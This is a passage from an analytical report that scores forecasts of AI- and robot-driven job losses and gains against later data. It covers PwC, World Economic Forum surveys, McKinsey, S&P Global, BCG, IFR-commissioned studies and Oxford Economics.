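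| Share of high-risk jobs automated | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.3 million | 7.2 million | +0.9 million |
| 67% (PwC) | 7.0 million | 7.2 million | +0.2 million |
| 75% | 7.9 million | 7.2 million | −0.7 million |
| 100% | 10.5 million | 7.2 million | −3.3 million |

PwC called a factor of two-thirds "reasonable" but acknowledged that the right factor was uncertain. At about 68%, jobs lost begin to exceed jobs created, and nobody could have known in advance whether 67% or 68% was right. PwC's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios differed by more than 3 million jobs.

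The third step has a deeper problem. PwC argued that its estimate of job losses already included the labour that AI saves, so subtracting that saving from the new jobs would count it twice. This is true of the output that Britain produced in 2017, but firms will presumably use AI to produce the additional output too. If the same output needs 20% fewer workers and output then rises by 20%, employment falls to 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of its original level, a loss of 4%, or about 1.4 million jobs. PwC's simple sum, which uses the same two inputs, would be more accurate if people spent their extra income mainly on work that is hard to automate, such as nursing.

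The largest gains in the forecast also come more from past growth than from anything specific to AI. PwC expected 1.5 million additional jobs in health and social work, 34% of the sector's total. It projected the sector's past growth of 3.17% a year forward to 2037 and attributed 46% of that growth to AI. An ageing population would raise demand for health care even without AI, and the calculation can't separate the two causes. The near-zero total is therefore best read as an assumption that new jobs will roughly match lost ones, as they often have. The forecast that manufacturing will lose 25% of its jobs while health gains 22% is more informative, because it could be wrong even if the total is right.

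### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

All of these forecasts need an estimate of jobs lost, and the closest to a current count is the monthly tally of announced job cuts from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers attributed 54,694 of these cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Real Estate In-Depth's *November Job Cuts Worst Since 2022* (2025), and 142,393 in the same months of 2026. CFi.CN reported a total of 214,218 since Challenger began tracking AI as a reason in 2023. Forrester's 2025 forecast implied about 23 million lost jobs, although it covered robots and ordinary software as well as AI.

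Employers' reasons for cutting jobs may have changed more than their decisions to cut them. Announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41% over the same period, while AI's share rose from 5% to 21%. Much of the fall came from the end of the federal cuts that the Department of Government Efficiency drove in 2025. Without the 293,753 cuts that Challenger attributed to that programme, the total still fell by about a fifth. If AI had caused many additional layoffs, the total would more likely have risen, unless other causes had faded at the same time.

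Forrester believes that many of these announcements are "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for cuts they are making to save money. Its analysts say that clients regularly ask how to replace a fifth of their staff with AI, and that nine out of ten of them have no tested system ready to do the work. Forrester predicts that companies will quietly reverse over half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, which will be hard to verify because nobody counts quiet rehiring. ITPro also described a survey by Orgvue, a maker of workforce-planning software, that gives the prediction some support. In it, 38% of British business leaders said they had made staff redundant because of AI, and 55% of them later admitted they had acted too hastily.

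The monthly figures are also very uneven. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, more than 16 times as many as in October. AI could not have improved that much in a month, so the jump must reflect when a few large companies made their announcements. Some of those plans will take years. Blumenfeld mentions Procter & Gamble, which said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. But the November figures also show more kinds of companies citing AI as a reason for cuts. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that these companies were now "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies", quoted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

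The count can also be far too low. American insurers, for example, announced 13,921 job cuts for all reasons in the first eleven months of 2026, but employment at insurance carriers and related firms fell by about 90,000 between October 2025 and October 2026, more than six times as much. Unannounced layoffs and unfilled vacancies probably explain most of the difference, though some of the decline may have nothing to do with technology. Even if AI had eliminated ten times as many jobs in the first eleven months of 2026 as employers reported, the total would be about 1.4 million, or 0.9% of American payroll jobs. That is still less than the 1.9 million or so that Forrester's forecast for 2030 implies for the same months, if the losses come at an even pace.

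## Forecasts drawn from surveys of employers

Employers decide how many people to hire and which machines to buy, so some forecasters ask them what they plan to do. The best-known example is the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs* report, which has appeared five times since 2016. The executives surveyed have been fairly good at naming the occupations that would shrink, but they have repeatedly expected automation to move faster than it did. The headline job totals depend heavily on how the Forum scales up their answers.

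### From a questionnaire to a global number

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* is based on a survey of 803 companies that together employ 11.3 million people, and an appendix explains the method. The Forum sent out the questionnaire through its own network and through regional partners, which it told to aim for the largest companies and leave out any with fewer than 100 employees. The results therefore do not cover small firms or informal work, and the Forum also excluded the public sector.

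Most respondents are senior. In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020*, 12% were chief executives and 59% were other top executives. Just over half worked in human resources. These people know their own companies' hiring plans, which a model of tasks cannot provide. But their answers do not cover companies not yet founded or the small firms that the survey leaves out.

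In 2023 the Forum turned the answers into a number of jobs in four steps:

1. Each executive chose up to three occupations for each of six groups. Three groups were for occupations that employ many of the company's people and that the executive expected to grow, shrink or stay stable. The other three were for specialist occupations, sorted in the same way.
2. The executive estimated what share of the workforce each group made up at the time and would make up in 2027.
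3. For each occupation, the Forum added up the changes in share across all the companies that had chosen it, then divided the result by the sum of the current shares.
4. The Forum multiplied this percentage by the number of employees in the occupation, using data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency.

The third step gives a small company as much influence as a large one. Suppose bookkeepers make up 20% of the staff at two companies, one with 200 employees and one with 100,000. The small company expects the bookkeepers' share to fall to 10%, and the large one expects no change. By the Forum's formula, bookkeeping shrinks by 25% (10 points lost out of a combined 40), but only 20 of the 20,040 bookkeepers, or 0.1%, would lose their jobs.

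The fourth step extrapolates far beyond the sample. The ILO had detailed enough figures for 820 million employees, and the survey had enough answers to cover occupations with 673 million of them. Each employee of a surveyed company therefore represents about 60 people. The 673 million are a fifth of the world's 3.3 billion workers and include nobody in China, India or Indonesia. Executives whose companies operated in those countries still influenced the percentages that the Forum applied to workers elsewhere.

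### Why the sign keeps changing

The table gives the headline forecast from each edition.

| Edition | Employers | Their staff | Forecast for | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 371 | 13 million | 2020 | 7.1 million | 2.0 million | −5.1 million |
| 2018 | 313 | 15 million | 2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 291 | 7.7 million | 2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million |
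| 2023 | 803 | 11.3 million | 2027 | 83 million | 69 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | over 1,000 | 14.1 million | 2030 | 92 million | 170 million | +78 million |

The World Economic Forum's forecast went from a net loss of jobs to a net gain, back to a loss, and then to a gain larger than the first. Executives' expectations may have changed, but the Forum also changed what it counted.

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016) estimated the net change in each broad family of jobs. Its figure of 7.1 million lost jobs adds up the net declines in six families, led by office and administrative work, and its figure of 2 million new jobs adds up the net gains in six others. If companies cut a million sales jobs and created 1.3 million others in sales, the Forum would have recorded a gain of 300,000 and no losses. This helps explain why the losses forecast in 2016 were about 0.3% of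 workers in the economies covered, compared with 8% in the 2025 forecast.

In 2018 the World Economic Forum calculated its totals differently, from the shares of the workforce in growing and declining occupations. Respondents expected growing occupations to rise from 16% to 27% of their workforce and declining ones to fall from 31% to 21%. The Forum's *Preparing the Future Workforce* converted these shares into 0.98 million lost jobs and 1.74 million new ones at the surveyed companies. The worldwide figures of 75 million lost jobs and 133 million new ones are each about 76 times as large.

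Shares of a workforce contain very little information about its total size. A company that expects to grow by a quarter without changing its mix of jobs will report the same shares for both years. To estimate the number of jobs, the Forum applied the shares to the ILO's estimate of non-agricultural employment in 2018 and its projection for 2022, adjusted to cover only large businesses. Any projected growth in employment therefore reduced the estimated losses and increased the estimated gains, regardless of the executives' answers.

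Employers surveyed for the World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Report 2020 expected declining occupations to fall from 15.4% to 9% of their workforce, a drop of 6.4 points, and emerging ones to rise from 7.8% to 13.5%, a gain of 5.7 points. Although the expected drop was larger than the expected gain, the Forum published a net gain of 12 million jobs. The table applies the employers' shares to an illustrative workforce of 1.47 billion.

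| Workforce in 2025 | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 billion (no growth) | 94 million | 84 million | −10 million |
| 1.57 billion (growth of 7%) | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million |

The second row matches the published forecast. This does not prove that the Forum calculated its figures this way, because two freely chosen numbers can be made to match any two results. But both numbers are plausible, and the Forum had used this method two years earlier. If it used it again, the net gain it forecast in 2020 came from a projection of overall employment growth, while the executives' answers pointed to a small loss.

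In 2023 the World Economic Forum multiplied its percentages by current employment, with no projected growth, and arrived at a net loss of 14 million jobs. It warned that this figure was highly uncertain and did not cover the whole labour market.

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) covered occupations with 1.18 billion workers, and farmworkers account for much of the forecast's return to a net gain. The report forecasts 35 million more farmworkers by 2030, which is 45% of the net gain. A survey of large companies is a poor source for this estimate because most of the world's farmworkers do not work for large companies. The Forum had warned in 2023 that the survey underrepresented agricultural employers.

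Three technology trends account for only 7 million of the net gain of 78 million jobs forecast in the 2025 survey. Respondents expected wider digital access to create 19 million jobs and displace 9 million, AI and information processing to create 11 million and displace 9 million, and robots to reduce employment by 5 million.

Comparisons between editions are unreliable. In 2020 the NZ Herald compared the new figures with those from 2018 and quoted a statement that "the rate of job destruction has gone up". The 2018 figures covered large firms outside agriculture worldwide, but the 2020 figures covered 15 industries in 26 economies. The samples of companies also differed.

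### The 2016 forecast against 2019 data

The 2016 forecast ran to 2020, when the pandemic destroyed millions of jobs for reasons that no executive could have foreseen. A fairer test stops at the end of 2019, four-fifths of the way through the period. If jobs disappeared at an even pace, the 15 economies should have lost about 4.1 million by then. (Two of the 15 are groups of countries, in South-East Asia and the Persian Gulf.) The forecast is fair to score because, although the World Economic Forum used "could" in the report, its press release, *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), stated flatly that the changes would lead to a net loss of over 5 million jobs.

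National statistics show that employment rose in the largest rich countries between 2015 and 2019, by about 9 million in the United States, more than 3 million in Japan and about 2 million in Germany. For the forecast fall in employment to be on course, the other 12 economies would have had to lose about 18 million jobs in total.

| Measure | Result at the end of 2019 |
|---|---|
| Signed error | −18 million |
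| Realised share | about −340% |
| Skill against "no change" | −0.3 |

China is the main uncertainty, because its working-age population was already shrinking. The predicted loss was only about 0.2% of employment in the 15 economies, which is probably less than the error in counting workers in China and India. The Forum had forecast almost no change in employment, so the skill score is only slightly below zero even though the realised share looks very poor.

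The Forum's forecasts for individual countries give a clearer result. It expected a net gain in only five of the 15 economies: the South-East Asian group, Mexico, the United Kingdom, the United States and Turkey. It was right about the United States but wrong about Japan and Germany, where it expected losses.

It also forecast that health care would lose more jobs than any other industry. Yet American employment in private education and health services was still growing in the last two years before the pandemic. Human resources chiefs at large health companies may have described their own plans accurately, but an ageing population creates demand for care whether or not those companies meet it.

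### Which occupations would shrink

Respondents did better at ranking occupations by job growth. In 2016 they expected office and administrative work to account for two-thirds of all job losses, and computing to be among the job families that grew. OECD employment data for 2012 to 2019 show the same pattern, with a catch-all category of clerical workers shrinking most and information technology professionals growing fastest.

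The first four editions all listed data entry clerks, secretaries and payroll clerks among the declining occupations, and data analysts and AI specialists among the growing ones. This consistency is only modest evidence of foresight, because computers had been reducing clerical employment for decades and anyone who extended that trend would have made much the same list.

Executives disagree more about other jobs. In 2020 the Forum ranked occupations by how often companies named them as rising or falling in demand, and business administration managers and machinery repairers appeared in the top 20 of both lists. These rankings reflect how many companies expect a change, but not how large they expect it to be.

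Respondents were also slow to anticipate a new technology. The Forum ran its 2023 survey between November 2022 and February 2023, just as ChatGPT appeared, and respondents expected moderate growth in the number of graphic designers. The 2025 edition ranked graphic designers just outside the ten fastest-declining occupations, which the Forum suggested might reflect the growing ability of generative AI to do knowledge work. Executives had noticed the change within two years, but that would have been too late for a student who chose a design course because of the 2023 forecast.

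### How much of the work machines do

The Forum also asks employers what share of work machines do now and what share they will do in a few years. Because it repeats the question, readers can compare one group of employers' forecast with what a later group reported. The figures below include the 2018 edition's estimates of working hours.

| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
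| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |

Respondents in 2020 expected the share of work tasks done by machines to rise by 14 percentage points in five years. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) found a rise of one point, or 7% of the predicted change. This comparison is a little harsh because only about half of the five years had passed between the two surveys. At an even pace, the share should have risen seven points to 40% by then, so 14% of the rise expected by that date had occurred. The forecast's error was six times that of a forecast of "no change", which gives a skill score of −5. The appendix to the 2020 edition says the questions looked ahead only to 2024, which would make the shortfall slightly worse.

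The Forum pointed out that it published the 2020 forecast amid lockdowns and remote working, when expectations of automation were high. Only 36% of companies had completed the survey by mid-April 2020. But the pandemic cannot explain the error in the 2018 forecast, when respondents expected the share of work done by machines to rise 13 points by 2022. It had risen five points by the turn of 2023, or 38% of the forecast increase. The 2023 respondents then forecast a share of 42% by 2027, the same level that the 2018 respondents had expected by 2022.

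All of these figures are impressions, since few companies measure what share of their working time machines account for. A change of one percentage point between surveys of different companies, 291 in one and 803 in the other, could easily be chance. The wording of the question is also ambiguous. According to the World Economic Forum's 2023 guide to the data, respondents estimated what proportion of time spent on a task "cannot be automated" and is "thus" spent by people. An executive whose company could automate half of its invoicing but had not done so would have no correct answer. Some respondents may have reported what machines could do, and others what they were already doing.

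The 2025 edition cannot settle whether the 2020 forecast was right, because the Forum changed the question again. Respondents now estimated that people did 47% of tasks mainly alone, that technology did 22% and that the two did 30% together. The result therefore depends on how the shared tasks are divided. Splitting them equally gives machines 37% of all tasks, which is four points above the 2020 level and 29% of the predicted increase. Machines reach the predicted 47% only if they are credited with about five-sixths of the shared work.

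The new question is better, since much office work now involves a person and a program working together. But changing the question ended the only series the Forum could use to check its own forecasts. Respondents expect the three categories to be nearly equal in size in 2030, and the Forum can test that forecast only if it keeps the new wording until then.

### AI job cuts, expected and reported

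McKinsey has published a similar comparison for AI over a one-year horizon. In its global survey of June and July 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the next year. In the 2026 survey, 14% reported that it had done so and two-thirds reported little or no change, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). The share expecting a reduction over the following year still rose to 39%, while 43% expected little or no change and 10% expected an increase.

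The share of respondents reporting cuts was 44% of the share that had expected them. If the same organisations had answered both surveys, at least 56% of those that expected cuts would have been wrong, and more if some of the cuts were at organisations that had not expected them. But different people answered the two surveys, so some of the gap may reflect who took part. McKinsey could remove this doubt by following the same organisations from year to year.

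If respondents are as far off as they were last time, the actual figure will be about 17% rather than the 39% they forecast, which is close to the 14% already reported. But one past error is a weak basis for correcting the forecast, and the next gap could well be smaller because AI agents have become much more capable since the 2025 survey.

Even an accurate figure would be little help in estimating the number of jobs lost, because it counts organisations. In a survey of 100 companies with 1,000 employees each, the result would be 14% if 14 companies cut staff because of AI, whatever the size of the cuts. If each of the 14 cut 1% of its workforce, 140 of the 100,000 employees would lose their jobs, or 0.14%. If each cut 20%, 2,800 would, or 2.8%. Newspapers that turn "39% of companies expect cuts" into a forecast of mass unemployment are making their own assumption about the size of the cuts.

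A survey by S&P Global, a financial data company, shows the same pattern only among large firms. De Lima, Johnston and Malin report the results as a net balance, which is the percentage of businesses that added staff because of AI minus the percentage that cut staff.

| Net balance, percentage points | Past 12 months | Next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses | −5 | −2 |
| Large businesses | −8 | −13 |

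Businesses overall expected AI to reduce employment less in the coming year than it had in the past year. Small and medium-sized firms expected slight gains, with balances of +3 and +2. Large firms, like McKinsey's respondents, expected the effect to worsen. It is not yet possible to tell whether anyone was too pessimistic, because the forecasts and the reports cover different years. S&P Global's next survey will allow a proper check.

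A net balance also doesn't show how many businesses changed their headcount. A figure of −5 could mean that 5% of businesses cut staff and none added any, or that 30% cut staff and 25% added some.

On this measure, McKinsey's latest forecast would be −29 points, more than twice as negative as the figure for large firms in the S&P Global survey. The difference is too large to come from company size alone. Respondents to a survey about the state of AI may be more involved with the technology than the average manager, and they may interpret a question about AI and headcount differently. Two reputable surveys in the same year produced such different results that neither can safely be assumed to represent employers in general.

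Executives may also struggle to separate AI's effect on their workforce from other causes, so they may correctly predict a fall in headcount but give the wrong reason for it. De Lima and colleagues reported that 83% of the roughly 1,200 companies in S&P Global's worldwide share index had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, and concluded that AI could not be the only cause. In a related survey, only 24% of respondents named headcount reduction as an aim of their AI projects, while 64% named more efficient processes.

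## Forecasts about industrial robots and factory jobs

The number of robots in use is easier to check than the share of a company's work that machines do, which managers can only guess. Robot makers know how many robots they have sold, and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, collects data from nearly all suppliers to estimate how many are in use, according to its *World Robotics Industrial Robots*. BCG's forecast of that number came fairly close. Statistical offices count factory workers, but the number of jobs that robots create or destroy is still an estimate, even for years long past.

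### The forecasts of the early 1980s

American researchers were trying to estimate the effect of robots on jobs by the early 1980s. Ayres and Miller (1981), in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots*, treated the displacement of workers as one of several short-term problems of transition. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, estimated how many jobs robots would create and displace in the United States and in Michigan by 1990. They argued that robots were another stage in the history of automation and that their effects would be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

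The Hunts were right about the pace. *Positive Impact of Industrial Robots on Employment* (Gorle and Clive, 2011) reports that American factories had 52 robots for every 10,000 workers in 2000, ten years after the Hunts' target date. That is roughly 90,000 robots among about 17 million workers. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later estimated that each robot added between 1990 and 2007 replaced about 3.3 American workers, according to Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* At that rate, the robots in use in 2000 would have replaced about 300,000 people, or less than 2% of the factory workforce.

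### BCG's cost model

In 2015 BCG forecast that the slow spread of robots was about to speed up. It modelled this by comparing the hourly cost of a robot with that of a worker, and assumed that manufacturers would start to invest heavily once the robot was 15% cheaper. *Takeoff in robotics will power the next productivity surge in manufacturing* (2015), a Robohub article that carried BCG's press release, gives the cost of spot welding in an American car factory as about $8 an hour for a robot and $25 for a worker. The threshold for spot welding was therefore $21.25 an hour, which carmakers had passed long before.

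The threshold matters more where wages are low. A factory that pays $9 an hour would wait until a robot cost $7.65 an hour, so it would not buy one that cost $8. If wages rose by 5%, the threshold would move to $8.03 and the same robot would be worth buying. BCG also forecast that the price of a spot-welding robot would fall by 22% between 2014 and 2025 while performance improved by about 5% a year, which together would cut the equipment cost of each weld by more than half.

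BCG applied this reasoning to "more than 2,600" combinations of five common robot set-ups, 21 industries and 25 countries, and estimated how quickly manufacturers would adopt robots in each. It concluded that the number of robots in use would grow by about 10% a year, up from 2–3%. Consultancy.uk's *Robots will perform 25% of industrial work by 2025* (2015) puts the total at 1.4 million robots at the time and 4 million by 2025.

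The actual number in 2025 was 5 million, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Signed error | −1.0 million |
| Realised share | 138% |
| Skill against "no change" | 0.72 |
| Skill against growth of 2.5% a year | 0.68 |

This forecast was among the most accurate in the field, and it erred on the cautious side. BCG also expected annual sales to rise from about 200,000 robots in 2014 to more than 500,000 in 2025, or more than 700,000 with faster adoption. Factories installed just over 600,000.

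The score depends on the baseline, though. Robot sales had grown by about 9% a year between 2002 and 2012, according to Drives & Controls' *Robots ‘will create 2m jobs in eight years’*. Extending that growth from 2014 gives sales of about 516,000 in 2025 and 3.8 million over the whole period. Some of the 1.4 million older robots would still have been running, so the total in use would have been between 3.8 million and 5.2 million. BCG's 4 million is within that range. Its detailed model was therefore much better than assuming no change, but probably no better than extending the past growth rate.

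### The right total from the wrong countries

BCG was much less accurate about which countries would install the robots. The table compares the shares it forecast for 2025, as Consultancy.uk reported them, with each country's share of the robots installed that year.

| Country | BCG's forecast | Installed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | slightly over 20% | 59% |
| United States | almost 20% | 6% |
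| Japan | over 10% | 6% |
| Germany | over 10% | 4% |
| South Korea | almost 5% | 5% |

Consultancy.uk is unclear on whether BCG meant shares of new robots or of all robots in use. China far exceeded the forecast on either measure, since IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts the number of robots in its factories at around 2 million. BCG also predicted that these five countries would keep buying nearly 80% of the world's robots, and they bought about 80%.

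If BCG's forecast shares were shares of new robots, it expected factories in China to install little more than 100,000 in 2025 and factories elsewhere to install about 400,000. Factories in China installed about 350,000, and those elsewhere installed about 250,000. The forecast total was nearly right because a large overestimate for the rest of the world partly offset an even larger underestimate for China.

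Companies in countries like the United States and Germany bought far fewer robots than BCG expected, even though the savings were largest there. This counts against BCG's cost model, which should have worked best where labour is expensive. The model included rising wages in China, but government support and cheap local suppliers may have mattered more to robot adoption there. Chinese manufacturers sold 55% of the robots installed in China in 2025, and the government has made robotics central to its latest five-year plan.

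### The share of tasks that robots do

BCG's other well-known forecast was that robots would do nearly 25% of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from about 10%. No statistical office counts tasks, and it is not obvious what one task is. A robot that makes 4,000 welds on a car might be doing one task or 4,000. Published copies of the press release also differ on the forecast for the four industries that use the most robots. Robohub's copy gives the figure as 40% to 45% of "manufacturing tasks", while AECCafe's *Takeoff in Robotics Will Power the Next Productivity Surge in Manufacturing* gives it as 30% to 40% of "automatable" tasks, which are only some of all manufacturing tasks.

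The number of robots per worker gives a rough check. For robots to do a quarter of the work in a region with 10,000 factory workers, they would have to do as much work as 3,333 more workers. The last column is calculated from the number of robots per 10,000 workers in 2024, as given in IFR's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways*.

| Region | Robots per 10,000 workers | Workers each robot would have to match |
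|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 267 | 12 |
| North America | 204 | 16 |
| Asia | 131 | 25 |

These requirements are far above Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of 3.3 workers per robot. At that rate, robots would do about 8% of factory work in Western Europe and 4% in Asia, less than BCG's estimate of 10% for 2015. BCG may have counted operations rather than hours of labour, in which case a fast welding robot would count for much more. But if a task means a certain amount of human work, the forecast of 25% was almost certainly far too high, even though factories bought more robots than BCG expected.

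### BCG's forecast for Germany

In September 2015 BCG published a separate forecast of how robots and software would affect German factory jobs, *Man and Machine in Industry 4.0* (Lorenz, Rüßmann and colleagues, 2015). "Industry 4.0" is the German name for connecting machines, products and computers throughout a factory. The report forecast that by 2025 companies would cut 610,000 jobs in assembly and production and create 960,000 others, a net gain of about 350,000, or 5% of the 7 million jobs in the 23 industries studied.

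With the help of 20 industry experts, the researchers looked at ten uses of the technology, such as predictive maintenance and self-driving vehicles inside factories. They estimated how each one would change the number of people needed at a single workplace, then scaled the result up to the factory, the industry and the country. The net figure also depended on assumptions about how many companies would adopt the technology and how much extra revenue it would bring them.

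| Extra growth a year | 30% adoption | 50% adoption | 70% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +130,000 | −40,000 | −180,000 |
| 1.0% | +530,000 | +350,000 | +200,000 |
| 1.5% | +950,000 | +760,000 | +600,000 |

The middle cell is the published forecast, and its gain comes almost entirely from the assumed growth. An industry with 7 million workers that grows by an extra 1% a year for ten years needs about 730,000 more workers if output per worker stays the same. Lorenz and colleagues attributed about 760,000 of the new jobs to additional revenue. The other 210,000 were for specialists in IT, data and research. Without the additional revenue, the specialist jobs would have offset only a third of the 610,000 lost, and the forecast would have been a net loss of 400,000.

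The table also makes the odd assumption that adopting Industry 4.0 reduces the number of workers but has no effect on growth. The best outcome for employment is therefore one in which few companies adopt the technology and German industry still gets the largest possible boost from it. In reality, a company can hardly earn extra revenue from technology it has not installed.

### What the 350,000 was measured against

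Lorenz and colleagues wrote that their analysis "does not forecast changes in overall employment". They left out ordinary market growth and other productivity gains, so the 350,000 is the difference in jobs between German industry with and without Industry 4.0. But they also compared the gain with "today's workforce" and contrasted it with earlier periods when factory employment fell, so a reader could easily expect 7.35 million jobs in 2025.

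The difference matters because German manufacturing was already losing jobs. According to Lorenz and colleagues, automation and offshoring cut its workforce by 18% between 1997 and 2013. At that pace, it would have lost about 820,000 of its 7 million jobs over ten years. German factories could therefore have lost 470,000 jobs even if BCG was exactly right about the effect of Industry 4.0.

German manufacturing employment grew until shortly before the pandemic, then fell, and ended the decade well short of a 5% gain. Anyone who took BCG's figure of 350,000 as a forecast of total employment was therefore misled. BCG's estimate of the technology's effect is much harder to judge, because so much else changed. Energy became far more expensive after Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, export demand weakened, and Chinese carmakers went from being customers of German industry to competitors.

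Changes in output help to separate these causes. Automation lets companies produce the same amount with fewer people, so employment falls relative to output, whereas high energy costs or weak demand reduce both. The earlier decline in jobs looked like the result of automation and offshoring, because German production rose while employment fell. The recent decline looks more like the result of weak demand and high costs, since production has fallen too. German robot installations grew by only 2% a year between 2020 and 2025 and fell by 8% in 2025, to fewer than 25,000, so a sudden rush to automate cannot explain the recent job losses.

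Robot sales, however, do not reflect the software side of Industry 4.0, and nobody can observe how much revenue German companies would have earned without it. The forecasts for individual kinds of work are a better test. Lorenz and colleagues expected jobs in IT and data integration to nearly double, a gain of 110,000, and jobs in quality control to fall by 8%. Checking those occupations within each industry would be less sensitive to gas prices, which affect the whole factory.

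### A public model of the same change

A few months later, two researchers at a German economic institute published a very different estimate. Mönnig and Wolter (2016), in *The Digital Transformation of Manufacturing Industry*, used a model of 63 industries that their institute had developed with public labour market researchers. They estimated that by 2025 Germany would have 10,000 fewer jobs (according to their introduction) or 6,000 fewer (according to their results section) than it would have had without digitalisation. Both figures are tiny in a country with more than 40 million workers.

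Mönnig and Wolter modelled how the change would affect the whole economy. They assumed about €1 billion a year of extra investment in equipment and €4 billion a year, until 2018, for faster internet connections. Manufacturers would then buy more IT and consulting services, use less material and need fewer workers for the same output. In the model, manufacturing and agriculture lose jobs, services gain nearly as many, and national output rises by 0.8%.

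Both forecasts compare jobs with a Germany without the new technology, so different baselines do not explain the gap between 350,000 more jobs and 10,000 fewer. Part of the gap arises because BCG counted only industrial jobs, while the public model included the service jobs that replace them. Much of the rest arises because BCG assumed that demand for new products and business models would bring in more revenue. Mönnig and Wolter wrote in their conclusion that adding such demand might reduce the job losses they forecast.

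Neither total can be confirmed, because an effect of 10,000 jobs would be lost to rounding in national statistics, and 350,000 is small compared with the changes that energy prices and exports caused. Mönnig and Wolter's paper was still the better guide for a government, because it identified the likely shift from factories to services without forecasting a large gain that depended on assumed sales.

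### Jobs credited to robots

The IFR has published forecasts of job creation as well as counts of robots. It paid the British research firm Metra Martech to study the subject, and as the robot industry's association it had an obvious interest in the answer. The 2011 study by Gorle and Clive predicted that robots would create 700,000 to 1 million jobs by 2016. RoboticsTomorrow's *Robots to Create More Than a Million Jobs by 2016* (2011) presented the top of that range as a minimum.

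In an update, *Positive Impact of Industrial Robots on Employment*, Gorle and Clive (2013) forecast 900,000 to 1.5 million new jobs between 2012 and 2016, and another 1 million to 2 million between 2017 and 2020. These add up to the 1.9 million to 3.5 million in MIT Technology Review's table. The IFR's general secretary, Gudrun Litzenberger, told the press that the study "proves that robots create jobs".

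The calculation for the car industry shows how the researchers arrived at these numbers:

1. They put worldwide employment in the industry at 10 million to 12 million.
2. They assumed that 10% to 15% of those jobs would not exist without robots, because hand-built cars would be too expensive or not precise enough. This gave 1 million to 1.5 million jobs "created by robotics".
3. They took the middle of that range and multiplied it by the industry's expected growth. In the 2011 study, 15% growth produced about 200,000 new jobs.

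The forecast depends on the second step, which Gorle and Clive called "the controversial column". They acknowledged that there were no agreed statistics for it. They discussed their estimates with a panel of robotics experts, and for the original study they had tested their conclusions on IFR members. They then added "downstream" jobs, such as selling phones and games consoles, arguing that factories could not make these products in such numbers without automation. Downstream jobs made up about 40% of the forecast for 2012 to 2016.

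This forecast cannot be tested against employment statistics, because no one records which car workers owe their jobs to robots. The forecast also hardly depends on how many robots companies buy. If car production doubled with no new robots, the number of jobs attributed to robots would also double. The method also does not subtract the jobs that robots take. Frank Tobe, who publishes a robotics trade site, pointed out this omission in Robohub's *Do industrial robots really have a positive impact on employment?* (2013), although he was sympathetic to the study and accepted its total.

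Gorle and Clive's own figures for individual countries show no simple link between robots and jobs. Between 2000 and 2011, South Korea more than tripled its number of robots per factory worker and kept its 3.6 million factory jobs. The United States more than doubled its ratio and lost 4.7 million jobs. Japan's ratio hardly changed, and the country lost at least 2 million. Robots were clearly not the main reason for the differences, but these figures are not evidence that robots created jobs either.

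The IFR has also argued, in *Post-COVID-19 Economy*, that the American car industry contradicts Acemoglu's findings, because employment there rose by 22% between 2013 and 2018 as factories bought more robots. The rise doesn't contradict them, because car sales were recovering from the financial crisis, and a carmaker with more orders buys robots and hires people at the same time. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared areas of the United States that were more and less affected by robots, which better separates the effect of robots from that of demand.

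Research covering more countries is less pessimistic than theirs. A London School of Economics study of 17 developed economies from 1993 to 2007 found that robots had raised productivity by around 15% but had no significant effect on the total number of employees. Guy Michaels, who co-wrote the study, presented these results at a press conference described in the IFR press release *Robots create jobs*, whose title claims more than the study found.

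The IFR has since moderated its position. Its *Impact of Robots* (2026), which replaced an earlier paper, predicts that robots will both create and displace jobs. It cites the World Economic Forum's projected increase in jobs worldwide as evidence of a net gain. But that projection covers much more than robots, and the employers the Forum surveyed expected robots to reduce employment.

### Oxford Economics' 20 million lost jobs

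The best-known pessimistic forecast came from the British forecasting consultancy Oxford Economics, which predicted in *How Robots Change the World* (2019) that robots would take up to 20 million manufacturing jobs by 2030. It also predicted that the number of robots would rise from 2.25 million to as many as 20 million, including 14 million in China.

Oxford Economics' forecast of up to 20 million factory robots by 2030 is on course to be much too high. Factories had 5 million in use at the end of 2025, so they would have to add 3 million a year to reach 20 million, five times what they installed in 2025. The IFR expects installations of 655,000 in 2026, rising to 806,000 in 2029. If that growth continues for another year, factories will install about 3.8 million robots between 2026 and 2030. Even if they scrapped no old robots, they would have 8.8 million, less than half the upper figure.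 To match the forecast, China would need seven times the roughly 2 million robots it has.

In December 2024, Oxford Economics looked back at its forecast. Lambert (2024), in *AI and robots in 2025*, called the prediction of rapid adoption in manufacturing "on target". He cited growth in the number of robots per worker, particularly in China and South Korea, but did not compare the number of robots with the 20 million his firm had forecast. Adoption has been rapid, as he says, but not nearly rapid enough to reach 20 million.

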